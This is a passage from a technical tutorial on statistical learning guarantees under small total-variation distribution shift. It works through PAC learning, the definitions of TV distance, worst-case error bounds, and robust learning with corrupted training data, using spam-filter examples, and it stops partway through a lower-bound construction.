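# Learning guarantees under small total-variation shift: why learners fail on nearby distributions and what certificates can still promise

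## What total variation distance measures, and what a learning guarantee says

Statistical learning theory is the study of when an algorithm can infer a general rule from limited examples, and how often that rule will be wrong. Its results, like those of an ordinary test on held-out data, apply to a particular probability distribution, which describes which cases occur and how often. A proof or a test can establish that a model does well on one distribution, but real use rarely follows that distribution exactly, so the practical value of the guarantee depends on how much of it still holds on the distribution met in use. Total variation distance (TV) is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that never produce the same case.

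Suppose a company has built a spam filter from last month's email, in which staff marked every message as spam or legitimate. The filter made 800 mistakes on 40,000 test messages and will now sort this month's mail. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) use almost the same example in *A theory of learning from different domains*, but their filter moves from a group of current users to a new user. They point out that users may largely agree on what spam is and still receive different mixes of mail.

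### Models, learners and error

Last month's mail is the reference distribution, P, for which someone proved the guarantee or tested the model. This month's mail is a nearby distribution, Q, if its total variation distance from P is at most ε, which is called the radius. The radius is an assumption until someone checks it.

A hypothesis, or model, is a fixed function from inputs to labels, such as the finished spam filter. A learner is the algorithm that produced that filter from labelled examples and would have produced a different filter from different examples. Everyday phrases like "the system learned to spot spam" don't distinguish the two, which causes problems only when the data change.

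The error of a hypothesis is the probability that it mislabels an input drawn from a given distribution. A filter can therefore have different errors under P and Q, and the test measured only its error under P.

Suppose the test messages are independent draws from P and nobody used them to build the filter. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the observed error and the true error differ by ξ or more is then at most 2·exp(−2kξ²), where k is the number of test messages. With k = 40,000 and ξ = 0.01, this bound is 2·exp(−8), about 0.0007. The observed 2% therefore supports the claim that the error under P is below 3%, with confidence above 99.9%. More test messages from last month would narrow the margin, but they would still only provide evidence about the filter's error on last month's messages.

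### PAC learning

A theorem about a learner applies to filters the learner has not yet produced. Such a theorem is usually a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning guarantee. It starts from a concept class, the set of functions assumed to contain the true labelling function. For spam, one concept class is all rules of the form "spam if the message contains at least one of these words", with a different rule for each list of words.

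The guarantee has two parameters. The accuracy parameter α is the error that the user is willing to accept, and the confidence parameter δ is the acceptable chance of ending up with something worse. (Textbooks often write ε for the accuracy, which invites confusion with the radius.) With that change of letter, the definition that Diochnos (2026) gives in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* runs as follows. For every distribution D over inputs, every function c in the concept class, and every α and δ between 0 and 1/2, the learner receives examples drawn from D and labelled by c, and with probability at least 1 − δ it outputs a hypothesis h with

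error of h under D < α.

The number of examples may grow only polynomially in 1/α, 1/δ, the number of features and the size of c.

Here δ bounds the chance of drawing a training sample that produces a bad filter, and α bounds the chance that an acceptable filter mislabels the next message. With α = 0.03 and δ = 0.01, at most one training sample in a hundred leads to a filter that mislabels 3% or more of the mail.

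This definition uses the same D to draw the training examples and to measure the error. Diochnos notes that this assumes the distribution does not change between training and deployment, and that the assumption is usually crucial for proving such guarantees.

The guarantee is distribution-free because it holds for every distribution D. A distribution-specific learner has a weaker guarantee, proved only for a named input distribution. Some guarantees fall in between and cover a family of distributions.

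Researchers accept the weaker kind of guarantee because the stronger kind is often computationally infeasible. *A Distributional-Lifting Theorem for PAC Learning* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual obstacle, which is that one can hide a hard problem, such as factoring, inside the distribution, so that even simple concept classes become hard to learn. If the features are independent of one another, much of this hardness goes away, and fast algorithms exist for classes such as DNF formulas (an "or" of several "and" conditions). But Blanc and colleagues call independence a strong and stylized assumption. It is false for email, where "account" appears far more often in messages that also contain "bank".

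Whether learning is possible at all, leaving computing time aside, depends on the richness of the concept class. The standard measure is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Two small cases, for messages that each carry a single numerical score:

- Rules "spam if the score is at least t" can label any one message either way, but of two messages they can never mark only the lower-scoring one as spam. The VC dimension is 1.
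- Rules "spam if the score lies between s and t" can label two messages in all four ways, but of three messages they cannot mark the outer two and spare the middle one. The VC dimension is 2.

Distribution-free learning is possible exactly when the class has finite VC dimension, as Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2023) recall in *Do PAC-Learners Learn the Marginal Distribution?*. A weaker condition suffices for learning under a single known distribution. Benedek and Itai showed in 1991 that it is enough if, for every accuracy level, some finite list of functions contains an approximation to each member of the class that is accurate to that level under that distribution.

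The two conditions can differ greatly. For example, the class of all labellings of an infinite set of messages has infinite VC dimension, so it has no distribution-free learner. But if P puts all its weight on three messages, a learner only has to memorise three labels.

### Four ways to compute the same distance

The definition of total variation distance compares events. An event A is any set of outcomes, such as "the message is a delivery notice", and

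TV(P, Q) = the largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A.

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that mail comes in only three types.

| Message type | P (last month) | Q (this month) | Absolute difference | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work mail | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| Newsletters | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Delivery notices | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.92 |

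Total variation distance (TV) is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Three types give eight events. The gaps for the single types are 0.06, 0.02 and 0.08. Each two-type event is the complement of a single type, so it has the same gap as that type. The empty and full events have gap 0. The largest gap is 0.08, so TV = 0.08.

Total variation distance also equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that P and Q assign to each outcome. Here, half of 0.16 is again 0.08. To see why half the sum always equals the largest gap over events, let A be the set of outcomes that are more likely under Q than under P. No event has a larger gap, because adding an outcome to A or removing one cannot increase Q(A) − P(A). Both distributions sum to 1, so the surplus of Q on A equals its shortfall everywhere else. The sum of absolute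 differences counts both the surplus and the shortfall, so it is twice the largest gap.

**Smallest chance that two coupled draws differ.** A coupling of P and Q is a joint distribution of (X, Y) in which X follows P and Y follows Q. The total variation distance is the smallest probability of X ≠ Y under any coupling. Feng, Guo and colleagues (2022) explain why in *A simple polynomial-time approximation algorithm for the total variation distance*: the probability that X and Y both equal a given outcome is at most the smaller of that outcome's probabilities under P and Q, and the best coupling reaches this limit for every outcome at once. In the table, the smaller probabilities sum to 0.92, so the distance is 0.08.

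The best coupling here draws a message from last month's mail and keeps it if it is a delivery notice. It turns work mail into a delivery notice with probability 1/10, and a newsletter into one with probability 1/15. The result has exactly this month's proportions, and the procedure changes 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08 of the messages.

**Accuracy of the best test.** Someone tosses a fair coin, draws one message from P or from Q accordingly, and asks an observer which it was. The best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2. A short calculation, which also appears in *Secure Distributed Hypothesis Testing* (2026), proves it. Let the observer answer "Q" whenever the message falls in some event A. The two chances of being right, one for draws from P and one for draws from Q, add up to

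(1 − P(A)) + Q(A) = 1 + Q(A) − P(A),

and the best choice of A makes this 1 + TV. At even odds the accuracy is half the sum. In the example the observer should answer "this month" for a delivery notice and "last month" for anything else, and will be right with probability ½·0.90 + ½·0.18 = 0.54. Pure guessing gives 0.50.

Some authors leave out the factor of one half. The "variation divergence" of Ben-David and colleagues is twice the distance defined here, so a variation divergence of 0.16 is a total variation distance of 0.08.

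### What a small value rules out

The coupling is the most useful way to picture a small shift. A distance of 0.08 means that we can treat this month's mail as last month's with 8% of the messages replaced. The replacements can be any messages. If the filter classified the original messages correctly but gets all their replacements wrong, its error rises by the full radius, 0.08, which is the most that a fixed model's error can rise.

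Total variation distance also ignores how similar outcomes are, so the radius limits how often outcomes change but not how much each one changes. If the mail server starts adding the same new footer to every message, a human reader will hardly notice, but no message from last month can now occur, and the distance between the two months is 1. An attacker who replaces one message in a hundred with other text, however bizarre, moves the distribution by at most 0.01.

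The observer who was right 54% of the time saw only one message. A thousand independent messages would contain about 100 delivery notices under P and about 180 under Q, so counting them separates the months with near certainty. Counting works because there are only three types of message, and distributions over whole messages are much harder to tell apart. Coupling each draw separately, as Feng and colleagues do for distributions with independent coordinates, gives an upper bound on how fast the difference can grow. If each single draw differs with probability ε, two sequences of m independent draws differ somewhere with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^m, which is already about 0.57 for ε = 0.08 and ten draws. This matters for learning because a model handles one message at a time but a learner takes in a whole sample, and samples from two nearby distributions can be far apart.

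### When the labels change as well

So far only the mix of messages has changed. This is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but each input keeps its true label. More delivery notices arrive, but every message that was spam in September would still be spam in October. Under joint shift, the joint distribution of inputs and labels changes, so labels may change too. Ben-David and colleagues allow for this by describing each setting with a distribution over inputs and a labelling function, either of which may differ between training and use.

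Total variation distance can be measured on inputs alone or on input-label pairs. Under covariate shift, if every message has a definite true label, the two distances are equal because the message determines the label. Under joint shift they can differ. Suppose the mail stays the same, with 30% newsletters, all of them legitimate, and the company then decides that half of the newsletters count as spam. The distance between the input distributions is 0, but the distance between the distributions of pairs is 0.15, because 15% of the probability has moved from "this message, legitimate" to "the same message, spam". No amount of unlabelled mail would reveal the change. A radius is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it applies to inputs or to pairs.

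### Two situations that look alike

"The learner has a guarantee for P, and the world is Q" can describe two quite different situations.

**In situation (a), the learner trains on one distribution and people use its model on the other.** The company trains its filter on September's mail and runs it in October. By October the filter is a fixed function, so we compare its error under Q with its error under P.

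**In situation (b), the guarantee was proved for P, but the learner is both trained and used on Q.** The company picks a learning algorithm because of a theorem that assumes words occur independently. It trains the algorithm on real mail, in which words are not independent, and uses the resulting filter on more of the same mail. The distribution stays the same between training and use, but it violates the theorem's assumption.

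Blanc and colleagues met situation (b) while designing an algorithm that reuses a learner whose guarantee was proved only for the uniform distribution. Their simplest idea was to split the data into parts, run the learner on each part and trust the result wherever the training accuracy was high. But some parts may be far from uniform, and for those there is no known bound on how many examples are needed before low training error implies low true error. Their actual algorithm sets aside a second sample from the real distribution, Q, and keeps the candidate that does best on it. The required size of that sample does not depend on the learner's original guarantee.

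In situation (b), a learner that reaches error α under P may not reach error at most α + ε under Q, even if Q is within ε of P. That bound holds for a fixed model, but a learner trained on data from Q may produce a different model from the one it would have produced from P, and the theorem does not cover that model. The coupling helps only a little. With probability at least (1 − ε)^m, a training sample of m examples from Q coincides with one from P, and then the old guarantee applies. This probability is about 0.37 for ε = 0.01 and a hundred examples, and practically zero for training sets of realistic size. Some distribution-specific algorithms work on P but fail when trained on a distribution very close to it.

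A stronger theorem can close this gap, which an ordinary PAC guarantee for P leaves open. Blanc and colleagues define a robust learner as one that may train on a distribution at distance ε from the clean reference distribution and still has, on average, an error under the reference distribution of at most a constant c times ε, plus a small term. This is a case of situation (a), despite its resemblance to (b), because the learner trains on one distribution and its error is measured on the other. Since the output is a fixed model, its error can rise by at most ε under Q if the distance is measured on pairs, which gives a bound there of (c + 1)ε plus the small term.

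If a filter has finished training and its error under P is below 3%, its error under any Q at distance 0.01 from P is below 4%, however badly its learner would have done on other training data. So a theorem about fragile learners is not evidence that a tested filter is about to fail.

A "distribution-free" guarantee does not protect against every shift, although the name suggests it does. In situation (b) it nearly does, because the guarantee holds for every distribution, including Q, so the mismatch disappears. In situation (a) it gives no protection against the change itself, because the theorem still requires training and use to share a distribution. A distribution-free learner trained on September's mail has a guarantee only for September's mail.

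## How much the error of a fixed model can rise

The messages that the finished spam filter labels wrongly form an event, W. The filter's error is P(W) under P and Q(W) under Q. No event has a gap larger than the total variation distance, so the gap on W is at most ε, and

error under Q ≤ error under P + ε.

This proof requires no assumptions about how the filter works or what data produced it. It also covers joint shift if W is a set of message-label pairs and ε bounds the distance between the distributions of pairs.

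### The shift that reaches the bound

By the coupling, a Q at distance t is P with a share t of the mail replaced, so

error under Q − error under P = t × (error rate among arriving messages − error rate among departing messages).

In the earlier example, delivery notices grew from 10% to 18% of the mail, and the total-variation distance between the two months was 0.08. If the filter mislabels 5% of delivery notices and 1% of everything else in both months, its error rises from 1.40% to 1.72%. The rise is 0.08 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 0.0032, a small fraction of the distance.

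The error rises by the full radius only if all the probability that moves comes from messages the filter labels correctly and goes to messages it mislabels. For example, if the filter's error under P is 0.02 and the radius is 0.01, we can construct such a Q by multiplying the probability of each correctly labelled message by 1 − 0.01/0.98 and moving the freed 0.01 to any message the filter mislabels. Q is then at distance 0.01 from P, and the filter's error under Q is 0.03. This construction works as long as the correctly labelled messages have a total probability of at least ε. If they have less, all of it can move and the error reaches 1. So when only the error under P and the radius are known, no better bound than min(P(W) + ε, 1) is possible.

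*Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Berrett and colleagues, 2026) separates the two halves of this construction. An adversary who can only add cases the filter gets wrong, scaling P down evenly to compensate, can raise the error to 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.0298. One who can only remove cases the filter gets right can raise it to 0.02/0.99, or about 0.0202. A total variation ball allows both, which gives 0.03. For a filter that is already accurate, nearly all the increase comes from the added cases.

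### When the model loses less

The construction works only if the filter mislabels at least one message. Under covariate shift, a filter that labels every possible message correctly therefore has zero error under Q, however far Q is from P.

Zero error under P is a weaker property, because Q may contain messages that never occur under P. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) covers a restricted case that rules these out by assumption. The adversary can use only losses that already occur with positive probability under P, so zero error under P stays zero. This holds only if the error is exactly zero. If mislabelled messages have a total probability of one in a billion under P, a permitted Q can raise that to slightly more than ε. No finite test can distinguish an error this small from zero. Even 40,000 test messages without a mistake show only that the error is below about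 0.000075, at 95% confidence.

Under joint shift, the error of even a perfect filter can rise by the full ε. When the company in the earlier example reclassified half of its newsletters as spam, the distribution of pairs moved by 0.15, and the error of a previously perfect filter rose from 0 to 15%. No filter that was perfect before the change could have avoided this, because a fixed function gives the same message the same label on both days.

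Labels can also be partly random, for instance when staff disagree about a message. *Lecture 4* (2024), from the University of Pennsylvania's course on trustworthy machine learning, handles covariate shift by averaging the loss over each input's possible labels, so that only the change in the inputs matters. If the filter's chance of being wrong is at most 30% on each message, its error can rise by at most 0.3ε.

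### Mistakes with different costs

Error counts every mistake as 1. Losing a contract in the spam folder costs more than letting an advertisement through, so let each outcome have a loss, with M as the largest loss possible anywhere. The exact worst case over all Q within ε of P is

largest expected loss under Q = ε × M + (1 − ε) × (mean loss over the worst 1 − ε share of P).

Chen and colleagues prove this by splitting each distribution in two, and the argument is short:

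1. If Q is within ε of P, then P and Q have a common part of mass at least 1 − ε. The remaining mass of Q, at most ε, has a mean loss of at most M.
2. The common part is a piece of P. Its mean loss is highest if the missing ε was the cheapest part of P, which leaves the worst 1 − ε share. This gives the upper bound.
3. To reach the bound, delete the cheapest ε of P and put that mass on the outcome with loss M, or on outcomes with losses as close to M as one likes if no outcome has exactly that loss.

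The second term is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR) in finance. Here it averages the loss over all of P except the ε share with the lowest loss, not over just the worst ε share. Equivalently, the expected loss rises by at most ε times the difference between M and the mean loss of that excluded share.

For example, suppose each correctly labeled message takes one second of someone's attention, each of the 2% that the filter mislabels takes 60 seconds, and the worst conceivable message would take 600. The mean loss under P is 0.98 + 1.20 = 2.18 seconds. With ε = 0.01, it can rise by 0.01 × (600 − 1) = 5.99 seconds to 8.17, nearly four times as much, although only one message in a hundred has changed.

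A looser bound is common in teaching. The Pennsylvania lecture derives expected loss under Q ≤ expected loss under P + M × TV, but defines TV without the factor of one half. With the definition used here, the added term is 2εM. That is twice what is necessary when losses run from 0 to M, because the derivation treats both the probability mass added and the probability mass removed in moving from P to Q as raising the loss.

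For a given ε, the possible rise depends almost entirely on M and hardly at all on how the model usually behaves. Consider a system that normally has zero loss but can cause a catastrophe with a loss of M = 1,000,000. At ε = 0.001, its expected loss under Q can reach 1,000. A million test cases from P without a catastrophe would support the claim that the probability of one under P is below about three in a million, which limits the expected loss under P to about 3, but the shift can still add nearly 1,000. Limiting the addition to at most 1 would require justifying a radius of one in a million, which is hard to do for any claim about catastrophic failures of AI systems.

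If the loss has no upper limit, the worst-case expected loss is infinite for every ε above zero. Replacing a share ε of P with a single outcome whose loss is 10, then 1,000, then 10 million, and so on, gives distributions that are all within ε of P but whose expected losses grow without limit. Many classifiers are trained to minimise log loss, and the log loss for a confident mistake has no cap, so a good average log loss under P implies no finite bound on the log loss under Q.

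The simplest way to keep the error finite is to cap the loss. Chen and colleagues instead limit where the bad cases can be. They use data to learn a region that contains at least a 1 − γ share of the true distribution with confidence 1 − δ, let the adversary add cases only inside that region, and control what lies outside it with a separate assumption about how heavy the tail of the losses is. Learning the region requires its own held-out sample of at least ln(2/δ)/(2γ²) cases, which is 738 for γ = δ = 0.05. Lowering γ to 0.01 raises this to over 18,000. The resulting limit on the error is finite, but it holds only for deployment data whose bad cases resemble the bulk of the old data.

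### Where a small radius is large

When overall error rises by one percentage point, the error for a small group can rise much more. Suppose messages in Welsh make up 2% of the mail and the filter handles all of them correctly under P. A shift with ε = 0.01 can replace half of the Welsh messages with other Welsh messages that the filter gets wrong. The error on Welsh messages then rises from 0 to 50%, while the error over all mail rises by one percentage point.

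In general, if a group has probability p under P, its error can rise by ε/p, up to a total of 100%. With ε = 0.01, the error can rise by 2 percentage points for a group with half of the mail, by 10 for a group with a tenth of it, and from 0% to 100% for a group with 1%. A shift that does this to the Welsh messages uses all of ε, so it can't also raise the error of another group. The bound doesn't identify which group will suffer, and good test results under P don't protect a group, since the Welsh messages had no errors under P. A separate limit on the shift within each group would help. The concern is also practical. Ren, Byun and Wilder (2024), in *Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift*, observe that many models fail to generalise to specific subgroups of a broader population.

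Repeated use has a similar effect. If a model has an error of 0.0001 under P, its chance of making at least one error on 1,000 independent inputs is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or 9.5%. A radius of ε = 0.001 is ten times the original error, so the error can rise to 0.0011 and the chance of at least one error to 1 − 0.9989^1000, or 66.7%. To keep that chance below 10%, the radius would have to be at most about 0.000005.

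These figures assume independence between uses. Without it, the same error of 0.0011 on each use could give a chance of at least one error as low as 0.11%, if all the failures fall in the same rare runs, or as high as 100%, if they are spread as evenly as possible across runs. The total variation distance for a single input does not determine where in this range the chance falls.

### Are real shifts chosen against the model?

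The Q that reaches the bound is P with added examples chosen because the model gets them wrong. Many researchers doubt that real data change in this way. *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts* (2024) argues that worst-case perturbations "might be too conservative in many real-world applications". Bansak, Paulson and Rothenhäusler (2023), in *Learning under random distributional shifts*, expect many shifts to come from numerous small, random changes in a population and its environment. *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* (2022) formalizes a related idea by assuming that a shift disturbs events of equal probability to a similar degree. Under this condition, the probability of the set of messages that the filter mislabels changes no more than that of any other equally probable set.

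A small example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common kinds of mail and the filter gets 20 of them wrong, so its error is 0.02. Next month a random half of the kinds become 2% more common and the other half 2% rarer, a total variation distance of 0.01. The error is as likely to fall as to rise, and the typical change (one standard deviation) is about 0.00009, less than a hundredth of the total variation distance. Even if all 20 mislabelled kinds become more common, the error only reaches 0.0204.

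This result holds only if the shift is spread out as well as random. Suppose a share of 0.01 of the mail, taken evenly from all kinds, turns into a single kind picked at random. The pick is independent of the filter's mistakes, so the expected error is still 0.02. But one time in fifty the filter mislabels the kind picked, and the error rises to 0.0298. The calculation also assumes that the arriving messages are as easy to classify as the old ones. If they are of a new kind and the filter gets 40% of them wrong, the error rises by 0.01 × (0.40 − 0.02) = 0.0038, even though no adversary chose them.

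The milder picture has some empirical support. *Out-of-distribution generalization* reports that the random, dense model has successfully described how data on refugee placement changed over time. But this is one application, and the people in the data had no obvious reason to seek out a model's errors.

In many deployments, someone or something selects inputs based on the model's output. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) describes both adversarial and natural shifts as a major challenge for deploying models in safety-critical applications. For example, a spammer can send variants of a message until one gets through, then send that one in bulk. If the filter misses 2% of variants, finding one takes about 50 attempts on average, and the filter then misclassifies every copy.

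Ordinary users can produce the same result without meaning harm. Suppose the filter wrongly blocks 1% of messages and makes no other mistakes, and each sender of a blocked message sends it twice more. The filter blocks the copies as well. Its error rises from 0.01 to 0.03/1.02, or about 0.0294, an increase of about 0.0194. The total variation distance between the old mail and the new equals this increase, so the shift reaches the bound exactly.

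Optimisation can also raise a fixed model's error. Suppose a spam filter catches 98% of the advertisements a program drafts, and its mistakes on the drafts are independent. If the program writes 100 drafts and sends the one with the lowest spam score, that draft has an 87% chance of getting past the filter.

A shift chosen to harm one model can also leave another nearly unaffected. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes such a shift for a simple model with random internal weights. The shift moves the average input in a direction chosen to greatly raise the error of a model with one particular set of weights, while barely changing the error of a typical model whose weights were drawn independently. The average rise in error across many models can therefore be small even when the rise is large for the model the shift was chosen against.

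The two results thus differ because the worst-case bound sets the difference in error rates between arriving and departing messages to 1, while the random model puts it near 0. A radius gives no information about this difference. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) notes that existing bounds for methods that guard against a worst case cover only no shift or the adversarial extreme.

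Some work takes a middle position by using knowledge of how the data will change. Sutter, Krause and Kuhn (2021), in *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information*, call learning under an arbitrary and unknown shift "hopeless" in general. They start from partial facts about the new distribution, such as the average age of the patients. Among the distributions that fit those facts, they choose the one closest to the training distribution, measured by relative entropy rather than total variation. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) searches for the worst case only among plausible shifts that a few parameters describe.

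Such knowledge is most useful when the shift is large but simple. *Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization* (2024) considers a normal distribution whose mean moves. A ball around the training distribution must be very large to contain the shifted one, and decisions that guard against every distribution in the ball become increasingly conservative. Moving the mean by one standard deviation gives a total variation distance of 0.38, and a ball of that radius contains distributions on which an adequate model has an error above 38%.

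The harm from an overly cautious bound depends on how the bound is used. In robust training, it can make the model itself worse. *Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts* (2021) warns that guarding against too large a set of distributions can raise the loss on those the model actually encounters. When someone is evaluating a finished model, a bound that is too high doesn't change the model and at worst leads them to reject a good one. A bound based on random shifts can be too low, which is more dangerous, and this can happen after a period in which the bound held. For example, a spam filter may face only harmless random changes in its first month, but by the third month spammers have had time to learn which messages get through.

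## Training on one distribution and using the model on another

A filter that labels every possible message correctly stays accurate when the mix of mail changes, but a company can't simply choose that filter. It has to use the one its learner produces from the training mail, and some loss of accuracy is then unavoidable for any learner, even with unlimited training data.

### Two worlds with the same training data

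Suppose a courier starts business in October. Its parcel notice, x*, never appeared in September's mail but makes up a share ε of October's. The rest of October's mail has the same distribution as September's, and every label in both months is correct. In one possible world, the courier is genuine and x* is legitimate, and in the other, the courier is a fraud and x* is spam.

The argument that no learner can do well in both worlds has four premises:

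1. The message x* has probability 0 under P (September) and ε under Q (October), so the distance between the months is ε.
2. The concept class contains a function for each world. The two functions agree on every message that occurs in September and disagree on x*.
3. The learner gets labelled messages from September only. Its training sample therefore follows the same distribution in both worlds, and so does the model it outputs.
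4. The model has to give x* a label.

Let r be the probability that the model labels x* as spam. Then x* contributes ε(1 − r) to the error if the courier is a fraud and εr if it is genuine. These add up to ε, so at least one of them is ε/2 or more. A deterministic model always gives x* the same label, so its error is at least ε in one of the worlds. A model that tosses a fair coin each time it sees x* has an error of ε/2 from x* in both worlds.

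More September mail doesn't help, because premise 3 holds for samples of any size. Unlabelled October mail would show that x* has arrived, but not which of the two worlds the learner is in, because the mail looks the same in both. A single correct label for x* would distinguish them.

The argument fails if the concept class is too simple for premise 2. If the class contains only rules of the form "spam if the score is at least t", and September had spam with a score of 7, then a notice with a score of 9 must be spam too. For this reason, some measures of distance ignore differences that don't matter for the class. Premise 4 fails for models that may abstain on unfamiliar inputs. Premise 1 can be relaxed when the sample is finite. If x* made up one message in 100,000 in September, a sample of 10,000 would still miss it about 90% of the time.

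The coin toss helps only if the learner can tell which messages are new. Suppose there are a million equally common texts, and either all of them are legitimate or exactly one is spam. The learner sees 10,000 legitimate messages, and in October the spam text's share of the mail, if that text exists, grows by ε. The learner could halve the loss only by tossing a coin on every text it hasn't seen, which is about 99% of the mail. It does better to call them all legitimate and accept a possible loss of about ε. Unlabelled October mail would help here, because it would show which text had become common.

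### When the training data are corrupted

In the courier example all the training labels were correct, but a company may also have to learn from an archive with the wrong mix of messages and some wrong labels. Now let P be the distribution of mail on which the company uses the filter, with every label correct, and let Q be the distribution of the archive. The total variation distance between them, measured on pairs of message and label, is at most η, the usual symbol for this radius in the literature on noisy data. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, call this setting TV noise. They describe an adversary who replaces a share η of the clean distribution with anything at all.

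The obvious learner picks the rule in the concept class that makes the fewest mistakes on the archive. With enough data its error under P is at most about 2η, and the proof uses the bound for fixed models twice:

1. The true rule makes no mistakes under P, so its error under Q is at most η.
2. The best-fitting rule makes no more mistakes under Q than the true rule, so its error under Q is also at most η.
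3. Going back from Q to P adds at most η, which gives 2η.

A finite sample adds a small term, which shrinks as the sample grows if the class has finite VC dimension.

No learner that outputs a deterministic model can improve on 2η in general. Let x* make up 2η of the mail under P, and suppose again that it is spam in one world and legitimate in the other. The archive contains x* just as often, but half of the copies carry each label. In either world, the archive differs from P only in that a share η of the mail has its label flipped, so it is at distance η from P. The learner gets the same data in both worlds, so any deterministic model it outputs gets all of x* wrong in one of them, for an error of 2η. Labeling x* by a coin toss gives an error of η in both. If η is 4%, x* makes up 8% of the mail, and the errors are 8% for the deterministic model and 4% for the coin toss.

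These bounds come from a harsher setting. In *PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002), the adversary knows the true rule, the distribution and the learning algorithm, and sees the whole clean sample before choosing which examples to replace. It may replace about a fraction η of them. Nasty noise is at least as hard as TV noise, because the adversary can use the coupling to turn a sample from P into a sample from any Q within TV distance η of P.

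For deterministic models, Bshouty and colleagues showed that an error of 2η is achievable and optimal. For models that may randomise, they could only show that no learner gets below η, so the best possible error for these models was known only to lie between η and 2η.

### What randomised predictions can achieve

A randomised model gives each message a probability of being spam and answers "spam" with that probability. Its error is the chance of a wrong answer over both the message and the model's random choice. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, showed that the best achievable error for such a model is 3η/2 if the learner is distribution-free, and η if the learner knows the clean distribution of inputs or can draw unlabelled samples from it.

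The comparison also includes two weaker adversaries. Under malicious noise, each training example is selected at random with probability η, and the adversary may replace only the selected examples. It can therefore add bad examples but can't choose which good ones to remove. Under label noise, the adversary may change labels but not messages.

| What the adversary can change | Best deterministic error | Best randomised error | Values at η = 4% |
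|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly selected examples (malicious noise) | η/(1 − η) | half of that | 4.2% and 2.1% |
| Labels only | 2η | η | 8% and 4% |
| Messages and labels, clean inputs unknown | 2η | 3η/2 | 8% and 6% |
| Messages and labels, clean inputs known | 2η | η | 8% and 4% |

These are worst-case values, and they leave out a term that shrinks with more data. An earlier paper, *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise*, showed that randomised models can tolerate malicious noise slightly above the limit for deterministic ones. According to Blanc, the best previous error at a practical sample size was 6/7 of the deterministic optimum. Reaching one half required a sample larger than the set of possible inputs.

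We can see where 3η/2 comes from by counting mistakes. Suppose the company collects 10,000 messages and the adversary replaces 400 of them. The true rule contradicts at most 400 of the labels the learner receives, so the best-fitting rule also contradicts at most 400. In the worst case, all of those labels belong to untouched messages. The filter may also misclassify all 400 messages that the adversary removed, because the learner never saw them. That makes 800 mistakes on the original 10,000 messages, or 8%.

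Blanc's learner halves the number of mistakes on the untouched messages. It looks for a filter that meets the following condition for every rule c in the concept class:

expected mistakes on messages whose received label agrees with c ≤ ½ × number of messages whose received label contradicts c.

The condition holds for every rule, so it holds for the true one even though the learner doesn't know which one that is. The true rule contradicts at most 400 labels and agrees with all 9,600 untouched ones, so the filter makes at most 200 expected mistakes on the untouched messages. Adding the 400 removed messages brings the total to at most 600 expected mistakes, or 6%. The condition doesn't involve η, so the learner can run without knowing how corrupt its data are, but stating an error bound still requires a value for η.

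### Why such a filter exists

To show that one filter can meet the condition for every rule at once, the proof sets up a game in which the learner chooses a filter and an opponent chooses a rule that violates the condition. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that a learner who may randomise does as well choosing first as choosing after the opponent has announced the probabilities with which it will pick each rule. The proof therefore only needs to find a good filter for each possible set of probabilities.

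Finding that reply is much easier, because the learner can treat each message separately. Suppose the opponent's rules classify a message as spam with total probability 3/4. The condition then holds on average if the filter classifies the message as spam with probability at least 5/6, whatever label came with it. If the opponent's total probability is 1/2, the filter must also classify the message as spam with probability 1/2.

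Blanc uses the same procedure in every case. With probability 16/19, the filter draws seven rules at random from the opponent's mixture and takes a majority vote. Otherwise it draws a single rule and follows it. If a rule drawn from the mixture outputs "spam" with probability 3/4, the filter outputs "spam" about 90% of the time, which is above 5/6.

The theorem proves that a suitable filter exists. To find it, the learner starts with any rule in the class, then repeatedly finds the rule for which the current filter violates the condition most and shifts some weight towards that rule. Each round amounts to a weighted search for a best-fitting rule, so a program that can already fit the class can carry it out. For an error within α of the optimum, the learner needs on the order of 1/α rounds and d/α² examples, where d is the VC dimension.

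The majority votes are essential, because a filter that only picks at random among rules in the concept class can do much worse. Suppose there are 25 equally common kinds of mail, and each rule in the class marks exactly one kind as spam. The adversary relabels the spam as legitimate, so every training label is "legitimate". A filter that marks everything as legitimate has an error of 4%, but it isn't in the class. A filter that must mark one kind as spam will, for at least one of the 25 possible true rules, choose the wrong kind with probability at least 24/25. It then misclassifies two kinds, so its expected error is at least 0.96 × 8%, or 7.68%.

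### Why 3η/2 is the limit, and how unlabelled data lower it

Blanc proves that no distribution-free learner can do better by combining the coin-flip message with a second trick. Suppose the class can label 1,003 kinds of mail in every possible way, and η is 4%. The adversary picks one kind to hide.

| Kind of mail | In use (P) | In the training data (Q) |
|---|---|---|
| The disputed kind | 3.9%, correct label | 7.8%, half with each label |
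| The hidden kind | 4%, correct label | 0.09%, wrong label |
| Each of the other 1,001 kinds | 0.09%, correct label | 0.09%, correct label |

Only the hidden kind with its correct label is more common in use than in training. It is more common by 4 percentage points, so the total-variation distance is exactly 4%.

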